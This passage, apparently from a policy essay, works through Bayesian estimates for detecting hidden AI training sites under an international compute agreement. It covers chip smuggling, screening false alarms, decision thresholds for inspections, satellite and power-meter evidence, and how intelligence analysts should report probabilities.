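where s is the standard deviation of the ordinary gap in percentage points. If s is 0.3, the ratio is only 1.4, and a 5% prior rises to 7%. If better records bring s down to 0.1, the same gap has a ratio of 23 and the estimate rises to about 55%. Money spent on accurate records from the start may therefore do more than money spent on chasing missing chips later.

Smuggling has already made records of AI chips less reliable. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from about 1.3% to 7.3%, which is far wider than the 1.5% that Plan A's developers expect to lose track of. The world's stock is growing so fast that these chips will matter less over time, since even 1.6 million of them would be only 0.8% of 200 million. Most of the buyers also work openly, so the Chinese government could probably find them if it wanted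 to cooperate. If it did not, it could blame smugglers for any chips it had kept back. Years of real smuggling would make this believable, and foreign inspectors would have trouble disproving it.

Deciding which chips to count may also become harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might one day pool ordinary gaming processors for training, and counting those would mean monitoring millions of private owners. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice a large effort of this kind.

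The most serious objection is that a fixed number of missing chips becomes more dangerous over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 two years later. Plan A tries to slow this by limiting research on training methods and letting the permitted data centers grow instead, so that a hidden project has few new methods to copy, though it might still discover them itself. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if university-grade hardware ever becomes enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement of this kind could work without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

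## From an estimate to a decision

No government yet keeps a full register of AI chips, so officials are more likely to come across an unexplained site than to find chips missing from a register. Suppose analysts notice a foreign building plot whose owner has applied for 200 megawatts of grid power, and no company has announced a project there. That much power could run about 145,000 H100s, enough to train a model of Grok 4's size in 100 days, but it could also run a smelter. All the numbers in the worked example below, including the costs and error rates, are illustrative.

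### One site and two orders

The analysts estimate a 90% chance that the plot is for industry or a power company, a 9.5% chance that it is for an ordinary AI data center (one whose owner hides nothing that an agreement forbids), and a 0.5% chance that it is for hidden frontier training.

They then confirm two orders. The first is for two complete sets of transformers and switchgear, so the site can keep running if one set fails. Half of AI sites this size would order two sets, but only one in 20 factories or substations would. The second is for liquid cooling for very dense racks.

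| | Industry or utility | Ordinary AI data center | Hidden frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any order | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of the transformer and switchgear order | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After that order | 47% | 50% | 2.6% |
| Chance of the liquid-cooling order | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| After both orders | 0.1% | 94% | 5.8% |

To get the last row, multiply down each column and divide each product by the sum of all three:

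Industry: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000045

Ordinary AI: 0.095 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0285

Hidden training: 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.00175

The chance of hidden training is 0.00175 ÷ 0.030295, or about 5.8%.

That is almost twelve times the starting figure, but the increase alone might mislead an official because most of it comes from ruling out industry. The analysts assumed from the start that one in 20 AI sites was hidden, so ruling out industry would by itself have raised the figure to 5%. The two orders raised the odds of a hidden AI data center against an ordinary one only from 0.053 to 0.061. They show that the site will run AI, but they are almost no help in judging whether its owner is hiding a training run.

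The result therefore depends mostly on how many ordinary AI sites the analysts expect for each hidden one, which here is 19. In a country with almost no commercial AI industry, they might expect only one, and so start at 0.5% for an ordinary AI site, 0.5% for a hidden one and 99% for neither. The same two orders would then give a 53% chance of hidden training.

They should also check for explanations they left out, such as cryptocurrency mining. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts and some mines as large as 500 megawatts. If 3 of the 90 points for industry belong to mines, and mines would place the transformer order half the time and the cooling order a tenth of the time, the chance of hidden training falls only to 5.5%, because ordinary AI sites are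 still by far the most likely explanation.

### False alarms in a large screening program

An agency that screens orders in bulk applies the same rule to thousands of buyers at once. Suppose it screens 10,000 orders, of which 5 come from hidden programs. Its rule flags 90% of the orders from programs and 1% of the others:

True alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, but only about 4% of flagged orders come from a hidden program. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the rule could flag at most about one in 2,200 honest orders.

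The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of lie-detector tests, works through a similar case in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. All 10,000 take a test that is more accurate than any real polygraph is likely to be. Depending on how strictly the examiners read the results, 95 to 99.5% of the people who fail are innocent. The review's "false positive index" is the number of false alarms for each correct detection, which is about 22 in the screening example above.

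The index depends far more on how common guilt is among the people tested than on the test's accuracy or the score that counts as failing. In one of the review's calculations, a criminal suspect who is already 50% likely to be guilty and then fails the test is 81% likely to be guilty. If an employee fails the same test in a workforce where one person in 1,000 is deceptive, the chance that the employee is deceptive is 0.4%.

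This suggests that an agency screening purchases should choose carefully whom to screen before refining the rule. If 2,000 of the 10,000 orders came from buyers with some earlier cause for concern, and those included 4 of the 5 orders from hidden programs, the same rule would produce about 3.6 true alarms and 20 false ones. About 15% of the alarms would be true. But the fifth program would go unscreened, and other programs will start to buy through companies with clean records once they notice the pattern.

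A second check on the flagged orders also helps if its mistakes have different causes from the first check's. An independent second check with the same error rates would leave about 4 true alarms and 1 false one. But if the first rule flagged honest buyers for using a warehouse address, and the second check relies on the same address, it might repeat half of the false alarms. About 50 false alarms would then remain, and only 7.5% of all remaining alarms would be true.

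Orders that pass the screen also pose a risk. The National Research Council warns that relying too much on an imperfect test can lead an agency to relax its other security work. The rule misses one in ten orders from hidden programs, even though an order that passes has only about a one in 20,000 chance of coming from one.

### How sure to be before acting

Whether 5.8% is enough to act on depends on the action. Let F be the extra cost of acting when there is no hidden program, such as the harm of a false accusation. Let M be the extra cost of failing to act when there is one. If p is the chance that the program exists, acting is better than doing nothing when:

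p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

An accusation is justified above a 10% probability of a hidden program if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false accusation, and above 90% if a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a miss.

M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. Asking the seller a question prevents little by itself, while an inspection could expose the program. An official with several options should also compare each one with the next milder one, because a strike adds little if an inspection would work. The table shows costs and benefits in arbitrary units.

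| Action | Cost if there is no program | Benefit if there is one | Better than the milder option above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the seller about the order | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| Demand an inspection | 50 | 400 | 12% |
| Launch a military strike | 10,000 | 500 | 99% |

For the inspection, the extra cost is 49.5 and the extra benefit is 350, so the threshold is 49.5 ÷ 399.5, or about 12%. At 5.8%, officials should question the seller but not yet demand an inspection. The screening program's roughly 104 alarms, at about 4% each, also justify questions but not inspections.

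A false alarm can cause more than embarrassment. A company accused over an honest order may stop reporting odd inquiries. Even when the suspicion is correct, a demand for an inspection can reveal to the owner how the analysts found the site.

The benefit of a strike is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes, since bombing a real program also kills people and may start a war. If the strike would cause more harm than it prevents, which could happen if the program's operators rebuild it elsewhere, even certainty that the program exists would not justify it.

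A threshold of 99% is also very hard to reach with purchase evidence because the calculation itself may rest on a mistaken assumption. Suppose the arithmetic gives 99.9%, but there is a 10% chance that a basic assumption is wrong and the true figure is 20%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 92%. Analysts should make this correction before they report a figure, since an official can't see which assumptions are doubtful.

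The table's numbers are value judgments. Engineers can't determine from a specification how many false accusations are as bad as one missed program. The National Research Council concluded that elected officials or the people they appoint should make such choices, with scientific analysis to make the tradeoffs clear. In procurement, the analysts would supply p and the officials would supply F and M. If the analysts raise p without saying so because they fear missing a program, an official who then applies a low threshold counts that fear twice.

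### Choosing the next observation

When the estimate falls between two thresholds, as it does here, the analysts have to decide what to look at next. They can compare possible observations by the likelihood ratios they expect from them. A plain average of the ratios won't work, because if there is no program, the average ratio of any test is exactly 1. Each possible result r contributes its probability multiplied by its ratio:

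P(r | no program) × P(r | program) ÷ P(r | no program) = P(r | program)

and these contributions add up to 1 for a superb test and a useless one alike. The average weight of evidence, in decibans, does not have this problem. For each result, multiply its probability if the program exists by its weight, then add up the products.

The table covers four observations of the 200-megawatt site. Industry is almost ruled out, so the table compares only hidden training with an ordinary AI data center, starting from 5.8%.

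| Observation and worrying result | Chance if hidden | Chance if ordinary | Average weight if hidden (decibans) | Hidden training, if found | Hidden training, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images show AI cooling plant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Power readings show large synchronized swings | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 16% | 3% |
| End-use check finds that the goods are not at the stated address | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 30% | 2% |
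| Site visit finds an undeclared training run | 0.9 | 0.02 | 13.9 | 73% | 0.6% |

An end-use check, in which officials go to the buyer's stated address to see whether the goods are there, is the best next step. An inspection is a stronger test, but it costs much more and isn't yet justified with the estimate at 5.8%. Either result of the check would settle whether to inspect, because a bad result would raise the estimate to 30%, well above the inspection threshold, and a good one would lower it to 2%, well below the threshold. If the check goes badly and an inspection then finds an undeclared run, the estimate reaches about 95%, assuming the two results are independent, but that is still below the threshold for a strike.

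An owner may refuse the visit. If 90% of hidden sites would refuse, and 30% of ordinary ones would too, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 5.8% to about 16%. Officials should therefore decide how they will interpret a refusal before they request the visit, or they may be tempted to treat it as proof.

**Satellite images** add nothing in the table only because the cooling order has already shown that the site will run AI. If images would show this kind of cooling plant at 90% of AI sites and 2% of industrial ones, finding it before the analysts knew of either order would have cut the chance of industry from 90% to about 17% and raised the chance of hidden training to about 4%. Images and cooling orders give much the same information, so the analysts gain most from whichever they get first.

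The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested images on two known data centers. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, a count of the cooling equipment gave a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Images can therefore expose false claims about progress and give a rough estimate of capacity.

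They can't show the chips inside or what the chips are doing. The study's author also doubts that analysts can reliably find unknown data centers, because the buildings may look too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which a classifier, a program that sorts images, recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. These views may both be right, since recognising a data center in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country for one. To calculate the likelihood ratio, an agency would need to know how often the classifier mistakes a factory for a data center, as well as its detection rate.

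The federation puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, so the analysts can probably wait a few weeks for an end-use check without losing much.

**Samples** are more useful in nuclear cases than in AI cases, because an AI training run leaves no particles behind. If swabs would pick up enriched uranium particles at 80% of secret enrichment plants and 1% of innocent workshops in a country with no nuclear history, finding them has a likelihood ratio of 80. The ratio was far lower for the traces on North Korea's melted tubing, because they might have come from Pakistani machines.

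**Power readings** are the nearest equivalent to a sample. According to the Institute for Progress, a simple meter at the data center could help distinguish training from inference. It is unclear whether this would work if the owner disguised the load or tampered with the meter. The reading has a ratio of only 3 in the table because ordinary AI sites also train models, and a hidden one may smooth its power use.

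People may know things that no instrument can measure. Scher and Thiergart list whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international inspectors among the ways to find secret AI work. The analysts would still have to estimate how often such a source is wrong.

### Monitoring by intelligence agencies

Most of these observations need some cooperation from the owner or the owner's government. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing without that cooperation. The agencies would try to find out where competitors have large numbers of chips and how they use them, much as they already track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. They would combine intercepted communications and human sources with satellite and infrared images and information about the chip supply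 chain.

The institute gives two reasons. Devices that verify what a data center is doing are useful only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported sites. Governments may also want an agreement before those devices are ready, and the agencies would then have to judge whether the other side was complying.

Two other recommendations in the report would support this work. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would build a registry of AI chips from sales records. The intelligence agencies would create a joint organization for Chinese technology and give its analysts access to all the raw intelligence on the subject.

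For the 200-megawatt site, the registry would show how many ordinary AI sites a country has, the number that determines the estimate. Intercepts and human sources could provide evidence about concealment, which the orders don't provide. Shared access to raw intelligence would let a skeptical analyst check a claim instead of taking another agency's word for it.

Agencies could probably give such assurances only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips, of which about 15.7 million have a known owner. They think analysts could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They expect observers to find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but they can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

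A cluster of 100,000 H100s could train a model of Grok 4's size in about 145 days, so the agencies should state what size of site their assurance covers. Suppose they would find 70% of hidden sites with 100,000 chips but only 5% of those with 1,000. If they found nothing, the probability of a large hidden site would fall from 5% to about 1.6%, but the probability of a small one would fall only from 5% to about 4.8%.

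### How to report the verdict

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, already requires American intelligence analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess alternative hypotheses, and name the signs that would change their view. They must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. This duty matters because the public heard so little of the dissents in 2002.

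The standards also define probability words. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20%, so it describes the chance of hidden training at the 200-megawatt site, which is 5.8%, but would also describe a chance of 19%. The report should give the number, because an official who saw only the words couldn't tell whether the site was above or below the 12% threshold for an inspection.

It should also avoid relying on labels such as "moderate confidence". ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. But NIU, the US National Intelligence University, notes that the standards never defined confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently. A range of probabilities would be more useful to an official. For the 200-megawatt site, the chance of hidden training is 1.2% if the official expects 99 ordinary AI sites for each hidden one,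 and 23% if the official expects four.

A one-page report on the site could look like this:

| Entry | Verdict on the 200-megawatt site |
|---|---|
| Question | On the date of this report, is the site meant for frontier training that its owner is hiding? |
| Hypotheses | Hidden frontier training 5.8%, ordinary AI data center 94%, industry or utility 0.1% |
| Evidence | Suppliers' records confirm both orders. Compared with an ordinary AI site, hidden training has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the transformers and switchgear and 1.2 for the cooling |
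| Deciding number | 19 ordinary AI sites for each hidden one, before any order |
| Main assumption | The country's cloud companies are still building sites of this size |
| Dissent | One analyst expects only four ordinary sites for each hidden one, because no cloud company has customers nearby, and gets 23% |
| What would change it | Goods missing from the stated address would raise 5.8% to 30%. Finding them there would lower it to 2% |

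The dissent matters because 23% is above the threshold for an inspection and 5.8% is below it. Averaging them gives about 14%, which would appear to justify an inspection, and the official would not see that the analysts disagree about one number.

The end-use check could settle whether to inspect even if the analysts never agree on that number. If the goods are missing, the majority's estimate rises to 30% and the dissenter's to 67%, and both support an inspection. If the goods are where they should be, the estimates fall to 2% and 9%, and neither supports one.
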